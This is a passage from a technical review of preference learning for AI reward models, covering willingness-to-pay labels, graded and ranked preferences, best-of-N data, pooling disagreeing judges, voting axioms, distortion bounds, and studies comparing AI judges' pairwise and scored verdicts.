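One remedy is to ask labelers how much the better answer is worth to them. Five paid labelers made more than 25,000 judgements of pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, they chose the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, though they never actually paid. Some of the amounts were in units of a reference improvement instead of dollars. The labelers reported that stating an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time per example.

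Whitfill and Slocum then trained a language model to match its implied reward gap for each pair to the stated amount, using a squared-error loss. On held-out pairs, its squared error was 55.92% lower than that of a model trained with DPO on the choices alone.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which complete model they preferred. Training on amounts chose a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. This is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information that the choices don't. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the difference. DPO also got most cases right without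 using any amounts.

In a simulation with a reward model as the judge, training on exact reward gaps led to a mean reward 50% higher than training on the winners. That is close to a best case for numerical labels, since people can't report exact gaps. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human data were more mixed:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
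| Preferred answer ranked first | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference is substantive | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is stylistic | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

An AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged which differences were important, substantive or stylistic. The model trained on amounts did better on important pairs and worse on style, which fits the theory. But random guessing would score 50% in the first row, so neither model predicted the labelers' choices well. The results also depended heavily on β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the figures in the first row were 50.0% and 65.0%, and with β at 0.25 both were 34.0%. The two models scored about the same on general knowledge tests.

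### Do the amounts measure size better?

The case against using Bradley-Terry to infer how much better one answer is than another is strong in principle. Almost everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both pairs have a win rate near 100%, so the model assigns them similar gaps, although the second difference is far more important. Even the correct link function would not convert how often people agree on a difference into how much they care about it.

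Whitfill and Slocum also argue that their data contradict the logistic curve, because the distribution of stated amounts has a sharper peak and thinner tails. This evidence is weaker because Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic curve for the noise in repeated judgements of one pair, while the distribution of amounts across thousands of pairs also depends on how much the answers in each pair differ.

The 55.92% reduction in error is also hard to interpret, because the test labels are amounts and only one of the models was trained on amounts. Squared error can be high simply because a model uses a different unit. Suppose the true amounts for three pairs are 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 gets every ratio right but has a mean squared error of 4.67. A model that predicts 2 for every pair gives no information about relative size, but its error is only 0.67. Whitfill and Slocum reduced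 this problem by rescaling the amounts to match the typical spread of Bradley-Terry rewards. Even so, the result shows only that the amounts are partly predictable, and they may still measure importance incorrectly.

Asking labelers to state amounts also brings back the problem of the unknown reporting scale. Dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation corrects for people who consistently name larger sums, but not for someone who exaggerates large differences and ignores small ones. On a small shared set, the labelers' judgements agreed about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum prove that their method finds the best model with enough data, but the proof assumes that every stated amount equals the true difference in value.

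For these labels, the labeler sees both answers, chooses one, and then says how much better it is. The experiments therefore support adding the strength of the preference to each comparison, rather than replacing comparisons with scores for individual answers.

### "Much better" and "slightly better"

A cheaper way to record strength is to offer a few grades, such as "significantly better", "better" and "slightly better". The difficulty is how to use them in training. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, review three common methods, each of which assigns a number to each grade:

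- The *margin loss*, which Meta used for its Llama 2 models, replaces the gap in the Bradley-Terry loss with the gap minus a margin. The margins might be 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better".
- The *scaled loss* multiplies the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1.
- *Soft labels* treat a grade as a win rate, such as 95% for "significantly better".

These numbers are guesses, and they have large effects. Suppose a reward model already puts a "significantly better" answer 2 points ahead of the other. The slope of each loss shows how strongly training would widen the gap further:

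| Loss | Pull towards a wider gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 0.12 |
| Margin of 3 | 0.73 |
| Weight of 3 | 0.36 |
| Soft label of 95% | 0.07 |

The margin loss has a gradient ten times as large as the soft label's, although both use the same judgement. The soft label's gradient falls to zero when the gap reaches 2.94, the natural logarithm of 19-to-1 odds, so the developer's choice of 95% sets the size of the gap.

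Afsharrad and colleagues apply ordinal regression to the gap between two answers. The model learns a threshold for each grade of preference, such as "slightly better", just as ordinal regression on ratings learns a threshold for each point of the scale, so nobody has to decide whether "significantly better" means two or three times as much as "slightly better". The method still assumes that the noise is logistic and that every judge has the same thresholds.

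Three base models were trained on each of two datasets and tested on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which both measure whether reward models prefer the better answer. The main version of the method had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. No other method did consistently well, so learning the thresholds seems to be a reasonable default, but its advantage is not large or reliable. The advantage was clearer when predicting the strength of a preference on a seven-point scale. On 448 held-out pairs, the method was within one grade 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best of the older methods when thresholds were added after training.

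Learned thresholds also tolerate some systematic mistakes. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label by one grade, the average score on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels.

When the new model preferred the wrong answer, it did so by an average of 0.50 points, compared with 3.83 for ordinary Bradley-Terry. This result needs caution because the method penalises large thresholds, which keeps all its rewards small. Dividing every Bradley-Terry reward by eight would reduce the average error by a similar amount without changing which answers the model prefers. The fall in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

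### Comparing one preference with another

Judges can give information about size without numbers or grades by saying which of two preferences is stronger, for example that A's advantage over B is greater than C's over D. Like an ordinary comparison, this answer doesn't depend on the judge's reporting scale. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, the order of all such gaps determines the values except for their zero point and unit.

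The result requires many gaps of different sizes. In the medical example, learning that the correction is a bigger improvement than either edit alone doesn't tell us which option to choose, because the two edits together could still be worth more. Comparing the correction with an improvement known to be worth as much as both edits together would tell us.

Kaufmann and colleagues try to avoid asking judges anything extra. Their method ranks comparisons by some sign of how strong the preference is, such as how quickly the judge answered, and trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the two rewards when the preference is stronger. It can rank each judge's comparisons separately, so that a fast reader doesn't seem to have stronger preferences than a slow one.

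One study tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot answers. Using agreement among the four judges raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry. Using whether a judge called the preference "clear" or "slight" added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time did poorly, perhaps because the judges also had to answer other questions about each pair.

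Agreement among judges is a kind of choice frequency, and Whitfill and Slocum say choice frequency can't distinguish a spelling mistake from dangerous advice. The success of judge agreement on RewardBench 2 doesn't contradict them, because the benchmark tests whether a reward model picks the right answer, not whether its scores reflect which answers matter most.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask the question directly. They add these judgements to DPO with the loss

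L = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(stronger gap − weaker gap)))]

which pushes the stronger preference's gap above the weaker one's. Training treats the weaker gap as fixed, since otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

They first derived the judgements from the scores in UltraFeedback in two ways. One method picked pairs of preferences at random, so strong preferences appeared more often as the stronger of the two. The other matched every preference with weaker ones so that all were equally represented. The table compares both methods with plain DPO and with DPO that used the actual score differences as margins. The last column is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than plain DPO's.

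| Method | Test pairs in the right order | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | n/a |
| Margins from scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Random pairs of preferences | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Equal representation | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The method with by far the best accuracy didn't produce the best answers. It ordered more weak preferences correctly but did worse on the strong ones, and accuracy counts both equally. This result supports the argument about trade-offs more directly than the error on held-out amounts does, because the win rate measures the model's answers. Random pairs of preferences did about as well as the actual score differences, so the order of the gaps seems to have been enough in this case.

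In a more realistic test, the AI model GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger, using a sample of 5,000. Training on these judgements gave a win rate of 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for margins from scores, but the method had no clear advantage in accuracy in this test. Chittepu and colleagues did not test it with human judges, who would have to read two prompts and four answers for every question.

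### What best-of-N data teach a reward model

Developers often create comparisons by generating N answers to a prompt, choosing the best, and pairing it with one of the others. The size of the gaps that a reward model learns from such pairs depends on N. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out the result for an error-free judge when the losing answer is a separate random draw from the same language model. The winner and the loser then come from independent sources, so a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, as in their earlier paper. An answer's score is the logarithm of how many times as likely it is to be the best of N as to appear in one draw. This puts all answers in the right order. If each individual answer is rare, an answer at percentile F is F^(N−1) times N as likely to be the best of N as to appear in one draw, so the gap between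 two answers is

(N − 1) × log(F₁ / F₂)

where F₁ and F₂ are their percentiles.

The gap between two answers at the 90th and 45th percentiles is 0.69 with N = 2 and 10.4 with N = 16, even though the answers and the judge's opinion of them are the same in both cases. If a developer then trained a language model with β = 1, the better answer's odds relative to the other would double in the first case and rise by a factor of 32,768 in the second.

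The formula contains only percentiles, not values, so the learned gap between two answers depends on how many of the language model's answers fall between them. Adding mediocre answers to the pool widens the gap between a harmful answer and an acceptable one, even though neither has changed.

In practice, the losing answer usually comes from the same batch of N as the winner, so it can never be better than the winner. A sufficiently flexible reward model can therefore always lower its loss by widening the gaps between their scores, and the size of those gaps depends on whatever limits the model's outputs. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the outputs have a fixed limit, the learned gaps approach those of the simpler case as N grows.

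These distortions can help a developer who cares only about order, because wider gaps are easier to learn from few labels. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated answers. A large N also leaves the reward model with few comparisons between middling answers. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

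## Comparisons pooled from judges who disagree

Most of the models so far give each item one latent value that all judges share, apart from noise. But people often want different things from the same answer. Suppose everyone values answer A at 3, while 60% of people value answer B at 2 and 40% value it at 10. If judges always pick the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. Yet B has the higher mean value, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2.

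Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because A would also win 60% of them if B's fans valued B at only 3.1. B's mean would then be 2.44, so A would be better on average.

Noise in people's choices can help. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, the 60% who prefer A by only 1 choose it just 73% of the time, while the 40% who prefer B by 7 almost always choose B. A then wins only 44% of the comparisons. But with less noise, A would again win most comparisons if the majority chose it more than five times in six.

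### Average win rates

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge was. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Omitting it is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

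Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if judges compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry still ranks items by their wins when the judges disagree. Voting theorists call an item's average win rate its *Borda count*. If judges make no mistakes,

Borda count of a = average over judges of F(u(a))

where u(a) is the value that a judge puts on item a, and F(u(a)) is the item's percentile among all the items by that judge's own values. Each judge can therefore use any scale, but a judge who cares enormously has no more influence than one who barely cares. Squared error on honest ratings would average u(a) itself.

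Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on simulated items with positions from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued an item at its position. Above 0.8, half the judges valued it at twice its position and the other half at zero, so the mean value still equalled the position. An item at 0.9 had a Borda count of 0.5, the same as an item at 0.4. The trained model's scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the mean.

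The two orders agree if all items are equally controversial, in the sense that the differences between judges' values and an item's mean are independent across items, have the same distribution for each item, and can be small. Answers A and B don't meet this condition because people disagree only about B. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of the means from pooled, error-free comparisons, however many there are.

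Borda counts also depend on the opponents. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, two equally large groups value three answers as follows:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The third answer is no judge's favourite, and the other two are equally common. If the third makes up 2% of the answers that judges see, DPO favours the second answer. If it makes up 4%, DPO favours the first, even though the judges' values are the same.

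Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each possible reply, then calculated Borda counts. Changing how often each reply appeared in comparisons could change the order of the replies in 20% of the questions and the top reply in about 9%. Nobody compared the replies, so these results come from a model of the survey answers, but they suggest that the problem isn't limited to invented examples.

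### Learning a spread of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single score. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. When answer a beats answer b, its loss is

L = −log Φ((μₐ − μᵦ) / √(σₐ² + σᵦ²))

This model is Thurstone's general law without the correlations, except that σ also includes disagreement between judges. A second version assigns a probability to each of several fixed values.

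They trained both versions on a public dataset in which half the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and the other half asked which was less harmful. The reward model couldn't see which question the judge had answered. To measure the effect, they calculated

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an answer)

which is lower when hidden context matters more. The first version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. The second version had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both detected the mixture, but they differ so much on the same data that a single r² is hard to interpret on its own.

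The reward models then chose between a safe and a harmful answer to *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into doing something it should refuse. The last column shows how often each model agreed with human judges about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Chose the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
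| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, judged by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, judged by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution reduced harmful choices only when each answer was scored by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises answers that do badly by either standard. That makes sense for safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject an answer. But this scoring would also reject answer B, which most people value at 2, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding the answer with the highest mean.

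### Telling groups of judges apart

If a developer knew which group each user belonged to, it could show A to the 60% and B to the 40%. The mean value would then be 5.8, higher than with either answer alone. Such groups are hard to find if each judge makes only one comparison.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a simple proof that it can be impossible to recover judges' preferences from their pooled comparisons. Suppose half the judges have one set of preferences and the other half have the opposite. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if every judge tossed a coin.

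Asking each judge to choose the best of three answers can show whether judges disagree or are indifferent. Suppose half the judges value a short, a medium and a long answer at −2, 0 and 2, and the other half value them at 2, 0 and −2. With logistic choices, judges pick the medium answer only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an econometric theorem that such choices determine the full distribution of preferences if values are a weighted sum of known features. For the theorem to hold, the features must vary enough, the answers a judge sees must not depend on that judge's preferences, and extreme preferences must be sufficiently rare.

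They tested this on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. The method alternates between estimating which group each user belongs to and training a language model for each group. For the two opposed groups, accuracy was 58.4% each when users chose among three options, and 51.5% and 55.0% when they chose between two. Pairs did slightly better for the third group. With the true group labels and plenty of data, accuracy for the opposed groups was 76.0% and 77.3%, so adding a third option helped but left most of the gap.

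Single comparisons are sometimes enough to recover what each group of judges prefers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if there are exactly two groups, each following Bradley-Terry, win rates among five or more items almost always determine both groups' values and sizes. Counting unknowns makes this plausible. With n items, each group has n − 1 unknown gaps between items, and the size of one group is also unknown. Five items therefore give nine unknowns and ten win rates, while four items give seven unknowns and only six win rates. Equally large groups with opposite preferences are one of the rare exceptions, and groups close to that case would probably take an enormous number of comparisons to separate. Developers also rarely know that there are exactly two groups.

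Several comparisons per judge make the task much easier. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time. This could mean that 60% of people always prefer A, or that each person picks A 60% of the time. Two different judges disagree 48% of the time in both cases. But if we ask the same judge twice, the two answers never differ in the first case and differ 48% of the time in the second.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, generalise this to

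(disagreement between judges) − (disagreement within a judge) = τ/2

where τ measures lasting disagreement. It is the variance across judges of their average verdict, with +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. Some judges may also see no difference and pick an answer only because they have to, which a "no preference" option would reveal. The formula assumes that a judge's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. People who try to be consistent would make their preferences look more settled than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data.

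Shirali and colleagues use several verdicts on the same pair to recover the order of the mean values. Suppose there are equally large groups and one judge from each compares B with A. Under Bradley-Terry the judges' odds multiply, so

P(all choose B) / P(all choose A) = exp(sum of the groups' gaps)

The unanimous verdicts therefore show which answer has the higher mean. The people in the opening example can be split into five equal groups, three that value B at 2 and two that value it at 10. The gaps add up to 11, so panels agree on B about 60,000 times as often as they agree on A. But 98% of panels are not unanimous, and the method discards them.

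This waste is hard to avoid. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any such loss that trains the language model directly and finds the right solution must ignore every panel whose judges disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the outputs. This uses all the data but requires knowing each judge's group. Two comparisons from each judge are enough for a partial correction to DPO.

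In a test with simulated judges who preferred long, short or medium-length text, a reward model agreed with the mean value 89.6% of the time when trained by the ordinary method and 93.9% of the time when trained on unanimous verdicts.

### Pooling as an election

Voting theorists judge election rules by *axioms*, conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, apply them to random utility models, the family that includes Thurstone's. They prove that a large class of these models satisfies a form of *Pareto efficiency*, which broadly means that if everyone prefers one item to another, the preferred item can't rank lower. In these models, adding a comparison also helps the item that won it. But the models fail some other axioms and don't always follow the majority.

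Suppose three judges rank three answers P, Q, R from best to worst, and two judges rank them Q, R, P. P beats each of the others by three votes to two. But if every judge compares every pair, Q wins seven comparisons and P wins six, so Bradley-Terry ranks Q first. Two of P's supporters could change this by pretending to prefer R to Q. Q would then have five wins to P's six, and P would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that judges have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way whenever a reward model pools their comparisons.

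The problems get worse when the reward model can't give every answer its own score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that when rewards are a weighted sum of features, Bradley-Terry and broad generalisations of it fail basic axioms. The failed axioms include Pareto efficiency, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026).

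A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose 60% of judges like long answers, 40% like short ones, and everyone prefers the more accurate of two equally long answers. Length matters so much to each judge that accuracy only breaks ties. The developer collects two kinds of comparison:

| First answer, compared with the second | Wins for the first answer |
|---|---|
| 1 page longer, 1 point less accurate | 60% |
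| 3 pages longer, 1 point more accurate | 60% |

A 60% win rate means a gap of 0.41, so the weights for length and accuracy must satisfy length − accuracy = 0.41 and 3 × length + accuracy = 0.41. The solution is 0.20 for length and −0.20 for accuracy. The model fits the data perfectly but penalises accuracy, even though every judge likes it. It would still penalise accuracy if up to about 7% of the comparisons were between equally long answers that differ by one point in accuracy.

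Some methods reduce such failures. Ge and colleagues adapt a voting rule that satisfies the axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that violates the axioms less often than Bradley-Terry does. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* also mentions a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss that limits the influence of near-duplicate answers, which would otherwise count as extra opponents.

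### How much average value can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how bad the consequences can be using *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average value to the average value a method achieves. Values run from 0 to 1, and each person's comparisons follow a Bradley-Terry model in which β multiplies the difference between two options' values, so a higher β means less noise.

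If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

Without a limit on how far the language model may change, ordinary RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda count, and its distortion is at most the square of this number.

| β | A person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
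|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose β = 5 and 1% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 99% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.004. The minority almost always picks the special answer over any other, while the majority picks the other answer only 50.5% of the time. Every pair therefore splits 50–50, so it's impossible to tell from the comparisons which answer is special, although its average value is 2.5 times that of any other.

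*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a language model whose answers no permitted alternative would beat more than half the time, rather than fitting a reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that this distortion guarantee holds no matter how the developer chooses the pairs or how far the model is allowed to change.

Ordinary RLHF has no such guarantee when the model must stay close to the original. Suppose the original model almost never writes the best answer, so training can only choose between two others. The first is mildly useful to nearly everyone, and the second is useful only to a tiny minority. If nearly all the comparisons set these two against the best answer, most people reject both, and the minority's few votes can rank the second above the first. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β. This is an extreme case of a wrong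 model fitting the most frequently compared pairs at the expense of the rest. It requires the compared answers to differ greatly from those the original model writes, and nobody has shown that the distortion can grow exponentially without that mismatch.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how much value real chatbots lose. Nash learning doesn't always find the option with the best average either. If judges make no mistakes, it chooses A over B in the opening example, just as Borda count does.

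### Whether the mean should decide

Averaging the ratings would choose B, but this assumes that a 10 means the same thing to B's fans as to everyone else. If their 10 corresponds to less than 4.5 on the majority's scale, A has the higher mean. Benjamin and colleagues found lasting differences in how people use rating scales, and these wouldn't average out if enthusiastic raters also tended to like B. Judges also have a reason to exaggerate if they know that the mean decides the outcome.

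Fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each judge's comparisons doesn't remove this difficulty. The noise in a judge's choices sets the scale of that judge's model, so a judge who chooses very consistently would count as having stronger preferences than one who wavers. The consistent judge may have stronger preferences, or may just be more careful.

Even with comparable values, people can reasonably want different things from a pooled decision:

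| Aim | Choice |
|---|---|
| Give more people the answer they prefer | A |
| Maximise the mean value | B |
| Maximise the value for the worst-off group | A |
| Minimise the largest loss to any group | B |

The last two differ because A gives nobody less than 3, but B's fans get 7 less from A than from B, while the majority loses only 1 if B is chosen. Comparisons alone can't support the third aim, because adding 100 to all of one group's values changes which group is worst off without changing any comparison. The fourth aim avoids this because the constant cancels when we subtract one answer's value from another's. Chidambaram and colleagues use the fourth aim to combine their groups' models. In a test on opinion-poll data from four countries, the largest loss to any group was 1.73 with their method, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

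A defender of majority choice can argue that each person should count once and that nobody should gain influence by claiming to care more. Someone who cares about total welfare can reply that the Pell Grant matters far more to the students who need it than a tidier answer does to everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues see merit in both views. They think regression might handle the Pell Grant case better, but warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

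Shirali and colleagues favour the mean, but they call the choice a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* teaches that developers can't avoid such choices and can only decide whether to make them consciously. A developer who pools everyone's comparisons and fits Bradley-Terry is using Borda count, even if unintentionally.

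## Comparing and scoring with AI judges

AI models now make many of the judgements that developers used to collect from people. They label pairs of answers for training reward models, grade answers in benchmarks and choose which of several drafts a user sees. The argument about unknown reporting scales only partly applies to them. A single AI judge can rate every item under the same instructions, so the scores don't mix strict and lenient judges, and its scale needn't change over time. But AI judges often give many items similar scores, and they could still be better or worse at comparing than at scoring.

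### Judging a lunar lander

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested this on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently between two flags. The simulator calculates a reward for every attempt, so Yu could check the judges against it. Yu pre-registered the study, writing down the tests and decision rules before collecting the data.

Two Gemini models, Flash-Lite and the stronger Flash, judged 2,046 short descriptions of how an attempt went from some moment onwards. The descriptions gave positions, engine use and the outcome, but not the reward. Each judge scored the descriptions one at a time from 0 to 10, compared them in pairs, and ranked them in groups of about seven. The table shows how often each method put two descriptions in the same order as the reward, counting a tie as half right.

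| Judge | Scoring | Ranking a group | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Comparing beat scoring by 8.2 points for Flash-Lite and 9.9 points for Flash, and both gaps are much larger than chance would explain. Flash, the stronger model, was better than Flash-Lite at ranking but worse at scoring. It gave almost half of the descriptions either a 0 or a 9, so half the pairs had equal scores. Only 2.7% of pairs tied in its rankings.

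Ties explain much of the gap. Without them, scoring orders about 63% of pairs correctly for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash, which is much closer to the figures for ranking. Leaving out ties makes scoring look somewhat better than it is, because pairs with different scores are probably easier than average.

None of the methods was very accurate, partly because many pairs had nearly equal rewards, and every method was close to chance on those. When one lander crashed and the other didn't, both judges ranked the pair correctly every time. They disagreed with the reward mostly when one lander "came to rest" and the other ran out of time. On those pairs, they agreed with it only 62–66% of the time. In 76% of these timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs. The simulator withheld the landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly, and the judges' instructions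 didn't include that rule. Yu considers the judges' preference reasonable, so the table probably understates how well they judged the stated goal.

### Preferences hidden by ties

Chatbot answers show the same pattern. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 score the answers in 7,000 pairs from 0 to 100 and then compare the same pairs directly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores.

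| | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with reference labels, ties counting half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain captured | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last row shows the judge's improvement over choosing at random, as a share of the improvement from always choosing the better answer. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although the reference labels favoured one. When it compared the answers in those pairs, it agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time, so it could often tell apart answers it had scored equally.

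These figures make comparisons look somewhat better than they are, because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to reject. Landesberg also reports that the gains were not universal in stricter tests that required choosing among four answers.

In a larger test with 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Almost three quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing the best answer to a given prompt.

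Comparison may sometimes outperform scoring just by using the scale better. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing papers matched human scores better because of where it placed papers on the scale, not because it ordered them better. The advantage disappeared after a recalibration that corrected for the difference in placement.

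### Confident wording

The strongest evidence against comparing comes from Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise*. They took pairs of chatbot answers and recorded which one an AI judge preferred. They then told another model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes, and had the judge choose again.

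The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing answers, but in only 9% when scoring each answer from 1 to 7. The results were similar for all three styles and all four judges, which were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Those models date from 2024, so the exact percentages may not hold for current judges.

A judge who gave every answer a 5 would never switch, so a low rate of switching isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. Some switches may also have been reasonable, since a reader could prefer a politer answer with the same facts. A neutral rewrite would be a useful control, because close preferences might change after almost any rewording.

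A second experiment addresses most of these doubts. Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only those rules. When both answers followed every rule, the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave equal scores to 85–93% of these pairs but declared a tie in only 2–7% when comparing. When one answer broke one or two rules but sounded more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while scores stayed about as accurate.

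Assertive wording could also distort public rankings of chatbots. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores.

### Less noise, more bias

The two sets of results are compatible because random error and systematic bias are different problems. Suppose one answer is better by g, the judge has a bias b towards the other answer's style, and the judge's impression of the gap has normal noise with standard deviation s. Then

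P(judge picks the better answer) = Φ((g − b) / s)

In the following example, comparing has a quarter of the noise of scoring. For the last column, we also assume that seeing the answers side by side doubles the bias.

| True lead of the better answer | Scoring: noise 1, bias 0.3 | Comparing: noise 0.25, bias 0.3 | Comparing: noise 0.25, bias 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 76% | 99.7% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 79% | 34% |
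| 0.1 | 42% | 21% | 2% |

Less noise makes the judge more accurate when the true lead is larger than the bias, but makes it choose the wrong answer more consistently when the lead is smaller. A majority vote has a similar effect if the judges share the bias.

One plausible reason why comparing answers might bring out a bias that scoring hides is that a difference in tone is easier to notice when the answers are side by side. A judge who checks a single answer against a list of rules may have no reason to consider tone.

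Rounding also hides small biases, for the same reason that it hides small differences in quality. If a judge's bias towards confident answers is worth 0.3 points and scores are whole numbers, a confident answer and an equally good but less confident one will usually get the same score. With values spread evenly between whole numbers and no other noise, the scores would differ only 30% of the time, but a forced choice would favour the confident answer every time.

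The studies tested opposite cases. Yu's descriptions had a uniform format, with little style to distract the judge, and most pairs differed in what happened. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately used answers that differed in style but not in content, or where the worse answer had the better style. A developer's own data will usually contain both kinds of pair, so a judge's average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show which method is safer. The developer could learn more by rewriting some of their own answers in another style and counting how many verdicts change.

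### Which answer comes first

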